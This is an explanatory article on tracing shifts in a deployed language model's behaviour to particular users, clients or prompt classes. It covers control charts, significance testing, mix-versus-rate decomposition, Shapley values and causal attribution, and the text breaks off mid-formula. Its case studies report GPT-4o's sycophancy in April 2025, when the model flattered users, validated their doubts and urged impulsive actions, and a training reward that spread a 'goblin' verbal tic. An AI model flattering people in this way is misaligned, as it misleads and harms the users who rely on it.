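# Tracing sudden changes in a deployed AI model's behaviour to specific inputs, users or kinds of prompt

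## What it means to attribute a change in a deployed model

Attributing a change in a deployed AI model means finding out which requests account for a shift in the model's behaviour or in its traffic. A deployed model is one that people outside the laboratory use, through a chat application, a coding tool or a programming interface (an API). Its operator usually watches a few summary numbers, such as how many requests arrive, how often the model refuses, how long its answers are and how many users complain. When one of these changes, the operator wants to know whether the change comes from all users or from a particular source, such as one customer's script, one version of the app or questions on one subject. The operator needs to know the source to choose the right remedy, such as emailing the owner of a runaway script or rolling back a faulty release.

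Much of the method predates language models. In the 1920s the statistician Walter Shewhart devised control charts to tell a real shift in a production line from ordinary variation, and network researchers later built tools to find the few addresses behind a surge of internet traffic. Less has been published on tracing changes in language models, and much of it consists of OpenAI's and Anthropic's investigations of their own products.

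### The path of a request

Training leaves a language model with a large set of fixed numbers, its weights. A deployed model's behaviour can change even when its weights haven't, because other parts of the system process each request before it reaches the model and each response before it reaches the user.

When a programmer asks a coding assistant to fix a failing test, the client program on her machine attaches settings to the request that she may never have looked at. One of them is effort, which controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a change to this setting. On March 4, 2026, the company lowered the default effort in Claude Code, its coding tool, from high to medium. Users soon complained that the tool felt less intelligent, though most of them kept the default anyway, and the company reversed the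 decision on April 7. Customers who called the same models directly through the API saw no change.

The client also sends a system prompt, the operator's standing instructions to the model. On April 16 Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 in a final response. Its engineers later removed lines from the prompt one at a time, ran a broader set of tests, and found a 3% drop on one test for two models. They withdrew the word-limit line on April 20.

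Changes to the conversation history can also alter a model's behaviour. The model carries over from one turn to the next only the text it receives again, so editing that text changes what it remembers. A change made on March 26 was meant to clear old reasoning once from any session idle for over an hour. Because of a bug, it kept clearing reasoning on every later turn, and Claude seemed forgetful and repetitive, but only to users who had returned to an idle session.

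At the operator's end, the request reaches some version of the model. This is the one stage where the weights may differ, and a new version can bring unintended habits. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Requests can also go to the wrong machines. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a routing error that sent some short requests to servers configured for very long documents. The error affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first and 16% in the worst hour.

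The servers compute a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and draw one. Anthropic runs its models on three families of chips, each with its own software. In August 2025, a rewrite of the code that draws tokens on one of these families exposed a fault in a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens. The shortcut returned badly wrong results, but only for certain batch sizes and model configurations, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A separate misconfiguration that month put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

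A model's answer can even depend on how many requests other customers are sending at the same time. A server handles many requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chips add numbers. Computers round as they add, so a different order can give a slightly different sum. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (September 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers asked an open model the same question about the physicist Richard Feynman 1,000 times. They got 80 different answers, even at temperature 0, the setting at which the model always picks its most probable token. All the answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, but at the next one, 992 went on to say that Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and 8 said "New York City". When the researchers switched to arithmetic routines whose results don't depend on batch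 size, all 1,000 answers matched. Trying one prompt once before a release and once after it therefore proves very little about whether the release changed the model's behaviour. Nothing in the experiment suggests that a busy server gives worse answers on average.

Finally, attribution depends on logging, because an analyst can only group requests by what the log holds. If the log omits the effort setting or the server pool, no later analysis of it will show that the problem was there. *Amazon SageMaker Model Monitor* (Nigenda, Karnin and colleagues, 2022) describes a commercial service that captures inputs and outputs but no intermediate data, files them by the hour, and joins them to later information, such as the correct answer, through an identifier that the customer attached to the request. Restricted access to data can also limit attribution. Anthropic said that its own privacy controls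 kept engineers from examining many of the problematic conversations they needed.

### Keys, slices and baseline windows

A **key** is the identifier by which an analyst counts requests, such as an account, an exact prompt or a client version. The choice of key determines which patterns the analyst can find. If 10,000 accounts each send the same prompt once, a count by exact prompt shows a spike of 10,000, but a count by account shows nothing unusual. If one account sends 10,000 paraphrases of a single question, the spike appears in the count by account instead.

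A **slice** is the set of all requests that share stated attributes, for example one personality setting on one model version. A slice defined by what the prompt asks or how it is worded is a **prompt class**. Prompt classes are harder to work with than other slices because requests come labelled with their client version but not with their subject.

The **baseline window** is the earlier period with which the analyst compares current behaviour. It should resemble the current period in everything except the suspected change, so the analyst should compare weekdays with weekdays and nights with nights. The baseline may also already contain the fault. The routing error at Anthropic began on August 5, 2025, but became obvious only at the end of the month, so a baseline taken from mid-August would have included it.

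### Concentration, size and cause

"The problem is in slice A" can mean at least three things: that the change is concentrated in A, that A accounts for the size of the change, or that A caused it. People switch between these meanings without noticing.

Suppose a service answers a million requests a week and its refusal rate rises from 2% to 3%, which adds 10,000 refusals a week. An analyst finds that one client version, which sends a steady 1% of the traffic, has gone from a 2% refusal rate to 30%. The change is concentrated in that client, but its refusals rose from 200 to 3,000, which accounts for 2,800 of the extra 10,000 and leaves 7,200 unexplained. Fixing that client would only bring the overall rate down to about 2.7%.

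The arithmetic does not establish that the client version caused even the 2,800. Perhaps most of its users work for one company and began asking that week about a subject the model declines to help with. To find out, the analyst has to vary the client version while holding the prompts constant, for instance by replaying the same requests under both versions.

The goblin case shows that one of these claims can be well supported while others are not. OpenAI found that ChatGPT's preset "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", which works out at roughly 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of the traffic. Mentions were therefore very concentrated in Nerdy responses, but these figures don't show how much Nerdy contributed to the increase, because a share of all mentions at one time is not a share of the *rise*. Measuring that would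 require counts inside and outside the Nerdy slice in both windows. After OpenAI retired the personality in mid-March 2026, mentions fell in one GPT-5.4 model, but GPT-5.5, which never had a Nerdy setting, used the words more than GPT-5.4 had.

The cause was a reward signal used in training to encourage the Nerdy style. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, it scored answers with creature words above answers to the same problem without them. OpenAI applied that reward only under the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, the habit grew by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The slice was therefore very useful for finding the cause, but switching it off could not remove a habit that training had already spread to other samples.

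The investigation also moved into training-data attribution, which means identifying the training examples that disposed a model to behave in some way. OpenAI did a simple version of this when it searched GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data for the offending words. Other methods score the parts of a single input, often its individual tokens, by how much each contributed to a single output. Some monitoring systems track such scores over time. The one that Nigenda and colleagues describe can raise an alert when an input feature that used to matter little starts to matter a lot. Training-data attribution and input scoring are both useful once an investigator knows where to look. But finding out what changed on a particular day, and for whom, requires comparing many requests from before and after the change, and neither technique does that by itself.

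### Whether the change is real

Investigators need to establish that a model's behaviour has changed before they look for the cause. In both the 2025 and 2026 incidents, Anthropic found it hard to distinguish the first complaints from normal variation in user feedback.

The standard error is the basic measure of how far a measured rate typically falls from the true rate by chance alone. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formulas for tests of language models, and they also apply to samples of production traffic. For a rate p measured on n independent responses, the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n). A refusal rate of 2% over 10,000 responses therefore has a standard error of √(0.02 × 0.98/10,000) = 0.0014, or 0.14 percentage points.

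That calculation assumes the responses are independent, but responses to the same user may not be. One person tends to ask similar things all afternoon. The infrastructure can also make a user's requests alike. Routing at Anthropic was "sticky", so a user whose request had once gone to the wrong server was likely to be sent back to it. Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, which adds a term to the variance for every pair of responses from the same group. If every user receives b responses, and any two responses to one user have correlation ρ, the extra terms multiply the variance by 1 + (b − 1)ρ. With 20 responses per user and a correlation of 0.1, that factor is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of 2.9, about 1.7, which brings it to roughly 0.24 points. The 10,000 responses then give about as much precision as 3,450 independent ones.

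Accounting for clustering can change the conclusion. Suppose the refusal rate was 2.0% in the baseline window and is 2.5% in the current one, with 10,000 responses in each. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. If all responses are treated as independent, it is 0.21 percentage points, so the rise is 2.4 standard errors, above the customary threshold of 1.96. With clustering, the standard error is 0.36 points, so the rise is 1.4 standard errors and there may be nothing to investigate.

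The correlation of 0.1 is only an assumption for this example, and an operator has to estimate its own because the value can vary a great deal. When Miller computed both kinds of error for Anthropic models on published tests, the clustered error was 3.05 times the naive one on a reading test with many questions per passage, and only 1.10 times on another. Those questions were grouped by passage, so the ratios don't measure how strongly real users' requests correlate, which probably depends on the behaviour in question.

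Clustering can also help when many of the same accounts appear in both windows. The analyst can then compare each account with itself, which removes the noise from some accounts always drawing more refusals than others. Miller recommends the same kind of pairing for comparing two models that answer the same questions. When the paired scores have equal variances and correlate at 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the difference.

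Small faults are still hard to detect. When misrouting affected 0.8% of requests, the overall failure rate would have risen by 0.08 percentage points if one in ten misrouted responses failed in some countable way. That is a third of the clustered error above. With a million responses in each window and the same clustering, the rise would be a little over two standard errors of the difference, so a large enough sample can make the fault detectable, provided that someone can count the failures. Counting them was the difficulty in 2025. Anthropic's evaluations missed the degradation that users reported, in part because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes.

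### When the change began

A comparison of two windows presupposes that someone knows where to put the boundary. A running test does without one. The standard choice is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which the Cambridge statistician E. S. Page introduced in 1954. To catch a rise, it updates one number per period:

S_t = max(0, S_(t−1) + x_t − m − k), with an alarm when S_t exceeds h.

The index t numbers the periods, such as hours, and x_t is the measurement in period t, such as the refusal rate. The mean in the baseline window is m. The allowance k is subtracted from each period's excess over m, and is commonly set to half the size of the shift to be detected. S_t is the excess accumulated so far. It starts at zero and can't fall below zero, so a long quiet period doesn't delay detection of a later rise. The same rule with the signs reversed detects a fall.

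Suppose the baseline refusal rate is 2.0% and the operator cares about a rise to 3.0%, so k is 0.5. The operator sets h at 2, and the true rate jumps at hour 4.

| Hour | Refusal rate x_t (%) | x_t − m − k | S_t |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.1 | −0.4 | 0 |
| 2 | 1.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.6 | +0.1 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 3.1 | +0.6 | 0.7 |
| 5 | 2.9 | +0.4 | 1.1 |
| 6 | 3.2 | +0.7 | 1.8 |
| 7 | 2.8 | +0.3 | 2.1 (alarm) |

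No single hour here stands out. The rule raises an alarm because the change persists, which is its advantage over a plain threshold on the hourly rate.

Raising the level h, called the decision interval in the documentation for the statistics package JMP, reduces false alarms but slows detection. The manual for SAS, another statistics package, describes the usual way to choose h and k together, which is to make the expected number of samples before an alarm large while the process is on target and small once it has shifted. JMP also offers a "head start", in which S begins above zero. This speeds up detection when the process is already off target at the start, so it would suit the first hours after a release.

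An alarm always comes after the change. In an example from *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), with h set to 10, the data shift at observation 200 and the alarm sounds at 212. To estimate when the change began, the analyst finds the lowest point of the running total computed without the floor at zero. *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) derives this estimate for the likelihood version of the rule. In the table, the lowest point is the last hour at which S_t was zero, which was hour 2. The estimated start is therefore hour 3, one hour too early, because the value for hour 3 happened to be high.

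An estimated date for a change in behaviour is useful because the operator can compare it with the list of releases. But it marks when the change became visible, and the defect may be older. In the 2025 incident, negative reports spiked on August 29, when a routine load-balancing change sent more traffic down a path that had been faulty since August 5. Even a perfect change detector would have led the operator to the load-balancing change rather than the original fault. Anthropic did not connect the spike with the load-balancing change at first because the change looked so ordinary.

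### Drift in the inputs

Inputs are easy to monitor, but judging outputs often takes an expert, so many monitoring systems watch the inputs and trigger a closer check only when these drift. Ginart, Zhang and Zou (2021) argue in *MLDEMON* that this is unsafe because input drift is neither necessary nor sufficient for a drop in accuracy.

The paper gives two reasons why a model's performance can change without detectable drift in its inputs. Inputs with very many dimensions can shift in ways that no sample of practical size will reveal. The right answers can also change while the inputs stay the same, which cannot be detected from the inputs alone. A simpler cause in hosted language models is a miscompiled sampling routine, which can spoil the answers to exactly the prompts that people sent the day before. The paper also asserts, without a separate argument, that drift is not sufficient to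 change performance. For example, many users may switch to a new subject that the model handles just as well as the old one.

To measure the effect of this weakness, Ginart and colleagues compared three policies for deciding when to pay an expert to check a classifier's output. One policy checked on a fixed schedule. Another checked only when a detector signalled drift, which for most of the data meant a shift in the model's confidence scores. Their proposal, MLDemon, used the detector to adjust the rate of checking but never stopped checking entirely. Over eight data streams and three measures of error, MLDemon had the best score in 19 of 24 comparisons. The policy that relied wholly on the detector averaged 62% worse than the best policy in each comparison. They also proved that this policy's worst-case loss stays large for any detector, however slowly the data drift, because it makes no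 checks if the detector never signals drift.

The streams included spam filtering, typing patterns, rainfall and faces, and the classifiers mostly date from before large language models, so the percentages should not be applied to those models, though the logical point still holds. An operator tracking refusals or a verbal tic has an easier task than Ginart and colleagues did, because a program can count the behaviour in the outputs without knowing the right answer. The operator still has to log the inputs with the outputs, because a refusal rate can rise when more people ask for things the model always refused (a mix effect) or when the model begins to refuse what it used to answer (a rate effect), and the total looks the same in both cases.

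## Separating a change in who asks from a change in how the model answers

To tell a mix effect from a rate effect, an analyst needs to know, for each window, each slice's share of the traffic and its refusal rate.

### The midpoint split

Write w_s for the share of traffic that slice s had in the baseline window, and r_s for its refusal rate. The overall rate is the weighted sum R = Σ w_s r_s. With a prime marking the current window, the change to explain is

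R′ − R = Σ (w′_s r′_s − w_s r_s).

Suppose the shares move to their new values first, while the rates stay where they were. Each slice then adds (w′_s − w_s) r_s. Next the rates move, with the shares already at their new values, and each slice adds (r′_s − r_s) w′_s. The two pieces sum exactly to the slice's change. If the rates move first, the pieces are (r′_s − r_s) w_s and (w′_s − w_s) r′_s, and they also sum exactly. Averaging the two versions gives the midpoint split:

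mix effect = Σ (w′_s − w_s)(r_s + r′_s)/2

rate effect = Σ (r′_s − r_s)(w_s + w′_s)/2

Suppose a service receives general questions and questions about computer security. General questions fall from 90% to 80% of the traffic, and the model refuses 2% of them throughout. Security questions grow from 10% to 20% of the traffic, and the share the model refuses rises from 20% to 25%.

| Slice | Share of traffic | Refusal rate | Mix effect (points) | Rate effect (points) |
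|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 90% → 80% | 2% → 2% | −0.10 × 2 = −0.20 | 0 |
| Security | 10% → 20% | 20% → 25% | 0.10 × 22.5 = 2.25 | 5 × 0.15 = 0.75 |
| All | 100% | 3.8% → 6.6% | 2.05 | 0.75 |

The mix accounts for 2.05 points of the 2.8-point rise, and the rates account for the other 0.75. An operator who saw only the total might have rolled back the model, though most of the rise came from people asking more about security.

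Using the midpoint is a convention, and the split depends on which change is counted first. If the change in shares is counted first, the mix effect is 1.8 points and the rate effect is 1.0. If the change in rates is counted first, they are 2.3 and 0.5. The half-point difference arises because the extra 10% of traffic also had a refusal rate 5 points higher than before, and the midpoint assigns half of that difference to each effect. If an operator restored the old refusal behaviour today, the total would fall by the full 1.0 points, because the higher rate now applies to 20% of the traffic.

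The split is also noisier than the total. With 10,000 responses in each window and the clustering assumed earlier, the rise in the total is more than five standard errors. But the rate effect is estimated from only 1,000 security questions in the baseline window and 2,000 in the current one, and their rise from 20% to 25% is about 1.8 standard errors. The operator could therefore be confident that refusals had risen without knowing whether the model had changed.

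The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa published a split of this kind in 1955, and economists still use it. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) applies it to a change in average exposure to AI, with cells that combine occupation, industry and seniority. Combining attributes soon produces more cells than the data can fill. For example, twenty client versions, fifty topics and thirty countries make 30,000 cells. The usual alternative is the Oaxaca–Blinder decomposition, which the economists Ronald Oaxaca and Alan Blinder introduced in 1973. It replaces the table of cells with a regression on the attributes, so it needs far less data. However, it assumes that the attributes' effects add up in a simple way.

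### How much of the mix effect belongs to one slice

The table gives security questions a mix effect of 2.25 points and general questions −0.20. It is tempting to read these as each slice's responsibility, but only their sum is fixed. Shares always add to 100%, so the changes in share add to zero, and an analyst can subtract any constant c from every rate without altering the total:

mix effect = Σ (w′_s − w_s)((r_s + r′_s)/2 − c).

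The figure for each slice depends on c. With c at 5.2%, the average of the two overall rates, general questions add 0.32 points and security questions add 1.73. With c at 2%, security questions account for all 2.05 points, and with c at 22.5%, general questions account for all of them. All three splits describe the same traffic, in which one slice could only gain share because the other lost it.

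Using the average overall rate as the reference is sensible, because a slice then contributes a rise if it refuses more than average and grows, or refuses less than average and shrinks. Whatever the choice, a report that names one slice's mix effect should also give the reference rate. (How concentrated a behaviour is in a slice is a separate matter, which analysts measure by its lift.)

If the reference differs between the two windows, the model's behaviour can appear to change when it hasn't. Suppose an analyst measures each slice's refusal rate relative to the overall rate in the same window. General questions go from 1.8 points below average to 4.6 points below, which looks like a large improvement, although the model treated them as before. Quintero, Stephenson and colleagues (2025) prove in *Common Functional Decompositions Can Mis-attribute Differences in Outcomes Between Populations*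 that two popular methods for dividing a prediction among its inputs have the same defect. In their simplest case, the outcome equals x₁ + x₂ in both populations, but the average x₁ differs. One of the methods centres each input's contribution on its average in each population, so it reports a change in how x₁ affects the outcome when only x₁ has changed. They show that a decomposition avoids this error if it doesn't depend on the distribution of the inputs, which in the refusal example means using the same reference for both windows.

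### When the total moves against every slice

A large enough mix effect can outweigh an opposite change in every slice. Suppose the shares move as before, but the model also becomes more permissive, refusing 1.5% of general questions instead of 2% and 18% of security questions instead of 20%. The overall refusal rate rises from 3.8% to 0.8 × 1.5% + 0.2 × 18% = 4.8%, even though the rate falls in both slices. The mix effect is +1.725 percentage points and the rate effect is −0.725.

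This is Simpson's paradox, which the statistician Edward Simpson described in 1951. An operator who reacted to the total would try to make the model less strict just after it had become less strict.

The paradox can also occur within a slice, where a change in the mix of questions can look like a rate effect. In the first example, refusals of security questions rose from 20% to 25%. That slice might contain two kinds of question, one about defending systems, which the model refuses 10% of the time, and one about writing attack code, which it refuses 40% of the time. If attack code went from a third of security questions to a half, the slice's refusal rate would rise from 20% to 25% with no change in the model. Measured with these finer slices, the entire 2.8 points would be a mix effect.

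A rate effect is therefore always relative to a set of slices, and it includes any change in the mix that those slices don't capture. *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications* (2023) makes the same point about experiments that fail to replicate. When differences between the original and replication participants seem to explain little, either the participants were similar or the researchers hadn't recorded the traits that mattered. This is a serious problem for language models, because nobody can be sure of having divided the prompts into fine enough classes. The direct remedy is to replay the same prompts under both versions of the model.

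### Several factors at once

Often more than two things change in the same week. Suppose the security questions double as before, some users move to a new client with a different system prompt, and the operator releases a new model. The old model refuses 20% of security questions under either prompt. The new model also refuses 20% under the old prompt, but refuses 30% under the new one. Half of the security questions now arrive through the new client, so the refusal rate for security questions is 25% and the overall rate is again 6.6%.

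As with the two-factor split, an analyst can switch on the changes one at a time and record how much each adds. These amounts again depend on the order, and there are six possible orders for three changes.

| Order of changes | Topics | Client | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics, client, model | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Topics, model, client | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Client, topics, model | 1.8 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Client, model, topics | 2.3 | 0 | 0.5 |
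| Model, topics, client | 1.8 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Model, client, topics | 2.3 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Average | 1.97 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The bottom row holds the Shapley values of the three changes. The mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed the idea in 1953 as a way for people who earn something together to divide the proceeds. Each person's share is the amount that he or she adds on joining the group, averaged over every order in which the group could form. If v(T) is the change in the total when only the factors in set T have changed, the Shapley value of factor j among n factors is

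φ_j = Σ_T [|T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] × (v(T with j) − v(T)),

where T runs over all the sets that leave j out, |T| is the number of factors in T, and the fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the factors in T come before j. With two factors, mix and rate, the formula reduces to the midpoint split.

Shapley argued for this average because it is the only rule that satisfies four conditions. The shares must sum to the total. Two factors that always add the same amount must get equal shares. A factor that never adds anything must get zero. If the total is the sum of two quantities, each factor's share must be the sum of its shares in those two. Calculating the shares exactly requires a value of v for each of the 2ⁿ combinations of n factors. With twenty factors, that is about a million values, so an analyst has to approximate.

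The table also shows that Shapley values don't predict what a repair would achieve. The client and the model each get 0.42 points, but undoing either one would lower today's total by a full point, because the extra refusals need both. The values depend on the list of factors too, and the share for topics dropped from 2.05 to 1.97 only because the analyst split the rate effect into two factors.

### Attribution through a causal graph

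In the example, the analyst knew the refusal rate under every combination of changes. In practice she has data from only two combinations, all old and all new, and must estimate the others. For example, she can estimate the old model's refusal rate on the new mix of topics in two ways. With regression, she learns the old refusal rate for each type of question and applies it to the new traffic, which gives 0.8 × 2 + 0.2 × 20 = 5.6%. With reweighting, she counts each security question in the old data twice and each general question 0.89 times, so that the old traffic has the new mix of topics. This also gives 5.6%.

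The regression and weighting methods agree when there are only two slices, but with thousands of attributes both rely on fitted models that can be wrong. *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (Quintas-Martinez, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) combines the methods, using the weights to correct the regression's average error. The combined estimate is right if either the regression or the weights are right.

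This work uses the framework from *Why did the distribution change?* (Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues, 2021), which starts from a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to those it directly affects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is the probability of each of its values given its direct causes. In the refusal example, the graph has one arrow, from topic to refusal. Replacing the old mechanism for topics with the new one gives the mix effect, and doing the same for refusals gives the rate effect. For a larger graph, the method replaces the mechanisms one by one, in every order, and averages each mechanism's effect over all the orders to get its Shapley value.

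Two samples always differ a little by chance, so this procedure would attribute part of the change to mechanisms that hadn't changed. To prevent that, Budhathoki and colleagues pool the two samples, label each record with its period, and test whether the label helps to predict a variable once its direct causes are known. If it doesn't, they estimate that variable's mechanism from the pooled data, so the procedure attributes none of the change to it.

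They tested the attribution on simulated systems of two to five variables with a known answer. With a linear model, which was the right type for these systems, and 500 observations, the errors across all variables summed to 0.29 on average, in tests where each altered mechanism had shifted by 1 to 5 units. A more flexible model, gradient-boosted trees, did worse at every sample size. They then applied the method to 30,718 records from the 1994 United States census to explain why men were more likely than women to earn over $50,000. The method attributed nearly all of the difference to the mechanism for occupation given education, and almost none to education itself or to pay given both. They compare this with a textbook case of Simpson's paradox, a 1975 study of graduate admissions at Berkeley that found women tended to apply to more crowded departments. No one knows the true answer for the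 census, so the result is only plausible.

In *Why did the Model Fail?*, Zhang, Singh and colleagues (2023) applied the method to changes in a model's *performance*, which is closer to what an operator wants to explain. A small shift in the data can affect the model's errors far more than a large one, which may not affect them at all. They estimate the missing combinations by reweighting, using weights from classifiers trained to tell old records from new ones.

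In one experiment, researchers trained a model to predict deaths in intensive care at Midwestern hospitals, after deliberately removing many older patients from the training data. When they applied it in the South, its Brier score, a measure of error in predicted probabilities, rose by 0.0366. Their method attributed 0.0108 of that rise, or 29.5%, to the difference in ages. After they added records of older patients and retrained the model, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6%.

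A second experiment used artificial photographs of faces and a model that guessed each person's gender. Zhang and colleagues altered between one and six of nine known mechanisms, such as how often the men wore lipstick, and checked whether the largest attributions fell on the ones they had altered. Average accuracy was 100% for one altered mechanism, 72% for two and between 85% and 93% for three to six. The scores for three to six are less impressive than they look, because random picking becomes more accurate as more mechanisms are altered and would be right two thirds of the time for six.

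Their test of sample size gives the most reason for caution about using the method on a live service. In a problem with just two mechanisms, where the true attribution to one of them was 0.169, the typical error was about 0.12 with 10,000 records and still about 0.04 with 50,000.

### Whether the premises hold for a language model

All of these experiments used small prediction models on tables or images, not chatbots. The methods also all assume that the analyst knows the causal graph, that each mechanism can change without altering the others, and that the old data cover everything in the new data.

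Without the causal graph, the question has no single answer. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which a model predicts Y from X. Its error changes by the same amount whether X causes Y and X has shifted, or Y causes X and Y has shifted, but the correct attribution is entirely different in the two cases. Operators of language models can work out the graph more easily than most, because the order of events fixes the direction of many arrows. The user picks a client and writes a prompt, and then the model answers. The method of Quintas-Martinez and colleagues requires only such an ordering, not the full graph.

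These methods need the log to record everything that affects both what users ask and how the model answers, which is difficult. Suppose a large company signs up, bringing many security questions and a strict system prompt. If the log doesn't record the customer or the system prompt, the analyst will see more security questions and a higher refusal rate on those questions, and will wrongly attribute the higher refusal rate to a change in the model.

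The second premise fails whenever users react to the model. Suppose that everyone whose security question is refused rewords it and tries once more. At a refusal rate of 20%, 100 questions produce 120 requests, and at 25% they produce 125. Security traffic grows by about 4% only because the model became stricter, but the formula counts that growth as a mix effect. Budhathoki and colleagues also exclude cases in which an adversary alters the data, but an operator of a public service can't exclude them.

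The third premise, called overlap, fails when a slice is new. If nobody asked about a product before its launch, r_s has no value for that slice and the midpoint formula can't be computed. Regression would have to extrapolate from other questions, and reweighting would have no old answers to count more heavily. Analysts often attribute the new slice's whole effect to the change in mix, but this assumes that the old model would have behaved just like the new one on that slice.

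In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) studied how much real prompts differ, using WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations that people had with OpenAI models between April 2023 and May 2024. Their LENS framework builds 192 pairs of prompt collections that differ in period, type of user or place. They compared the collections in each pair with MAUVE, a similarity score that approaches 0 for very different collections and 1 for nearly identical ones. Random samples of the same traffic scored 0.96. Collections from different periods averaged 0.54, different groups of users 0.61, and different places 0.05.

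Prompts from later months tended to be longer, with more explicit instructions about format, and heavy users often sent variations on a template. Similarity also fell as the gap between periods grew, which favours a recent baseline window. But WildChat's users got free access in return for their data, so the scores may not apply to a paid service. The periods were also roughly a month long, so the scores don't show how much prompts change from day to day. The score for places is so low that something other than local interests may be involved. One of the published examples from Paris is in French, although Seegmiller and Preum meant to keep only English prompts.

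They also measured how the drift affects a model. They trained small open models on one collection, trained others on prompts that matched the test, and had GPT-4o compare the answers head to head. When the collections differed in period, the mismatched models lost 44% of comparisons and won 37%. When they differed in user group or place, the mismatched models lost about 88% and won 1% or 2%. The average loss rate of 73% is the share of comparisons lost, not a 73% drop in quality. The similarity score doesn't predict the damage well, since user groups were more alike than periods but produced twice the loss rate. Part of that difference may come from the design, because in the comparisons over time both models trained on many of the same months.

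### A change that no group of users explains

In April 2025 an OpenAI update made GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to soften the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

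The users can hardly have changed much in two days, while the model changed for all of them, so the shift was almost certainly a rate effect, meaning a change in how the model answered. In its account, OpenAI doesn't attribute the shift to any group of users. Splitting the traffic more finely would have confirmed that the model was responsible, but it couldn't have shown what in the model's training caused the change.

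In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI first blamed too much attention to short-term feedback for the model's sycophancy. Three days later, it published a fuller account describing several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

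This resembles the table of six orders, where neither the client nor the model had any effect alone. Testing the changes one at a time would miss such a combination. Calculating Shapley values for three training changes would require eight models, one for each combination, and a measure of sycophancy. OpenAI's release tests did not include such a measure.

OpenAI did have an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model. If the operator assigns users at random, both groups send the same mix of requests on average, so the operator can identify any difference between them as a rate effect without a formula. But the test measured ratings, preferences and usage, and the new model looked good on those. OpenAI released it although some expert testers had said that its behaviour felt slightly off.

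Conversations that used memory, the feature that carries information about a person from one conversation to the next, were the closest thing to a suspect group. OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Both can be true because memory could strongly affect a few conversations and barely change the average. To settle this, an analyst would need the rates of sycophantic answers with and without memory, both before and after the update. OpenAI published none of these four rates.

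## Searching for the slice where a change is concentrated

A fault that badly affects a few users may barely move the overall rate. *MacroBase* (Bailis, Gan and colleagues, 2016) describes how Amazon's engineers repaired a failure in the DynamoDB database service but were left with an error rate of 0.15% to 0.25%. They put off the remaining work because the rate was so low, and were slow to realise that one malfunctioning group of servers was giving some customers far more errors than others. To find such a group, an analyst needs a way to score each slice of the traffic and a way to search the many slices that a log can define.

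### Lift, rate ratio and support

The **lift** of a slice is its share of a behaviour divided by its share of the traffic. In the earlier example of a service that refuses 3% of a million weekly requests, one client version sent 1% of the traffic and received 3,000 of the 30,000 refusals (10%), so its lift is 10.

Lift has a ceiling, because no slice can have more than 100% of the refusals. A slice with half of the traffic can't have a lift above 2, even if the model refuses nobody else. The **rate ratio** has no such ceiling, because it compares the slice with all other traffic instead of with the total:

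rate ratio = (a/n) / (b/m)

Here a is the number of requests in the slice that show the behaviour, out of n, and b is the number outside the slice that show it, out of m. The model refuses 30% of the client version's requests and 2.7% of all others, so the rate ratio is 11. Epidemiologists call this ratio the relative risk.

A slice can account for a large share of the behaviour and still be unremarkable. In an example from Bailis and colleagues, iPhone 6 devices produced 500 of 890 abnormal records (56%), but also 88% of the normal ones. The rate ratio was 0.18, so an iPhone 6 record was much less likely than others to be abnormal.

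Very small slices can have high ratios by chance. If a slice holds a single request and the model refused it, the slice's refusal rate is 100% and its rate ratio is over 30. Analysts therefore set a minimum **support**, which is the share of all occurrences of the behaviour that fall in the slice. Bailis and colleagues used a minimum of 0.1% in their tests, which would be 30 of the 30,000 refusals. A later version of MacroBase has a default of 20%, according to its documentation. That would discard the faulty client version, whose support is 10%, so an operator who wants to catch small faults has to lower the setting.

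Lift, rate ratio and support are each calculated from a single window. If the model has always refused many security questions, those questions will have a high lift every week, even when nothing has changed. To find a change, the analyst has to compare the scores with those from the baseline window. The faulty client version had 1% of the traffic and 1% of the refusals in that window, so its lift was 1.

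### One attribute at a time

In *Adtributor*, Bhagwan, Kumar and colleagues (2014) describe a tool that builds this comparison into its scores. They developed it at Microsoft to explain sudden changes in advertising revenue. It takes a forecast and an actual figure for every value of every logged attribute, such as each data centre or device type. For a language model, the baseline window could supply the forecast.

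The first score is explanatory power, the fraction of the total change that comes from one value v of an attribute:

explanatory power = (A_v − F_v) / (A − F)

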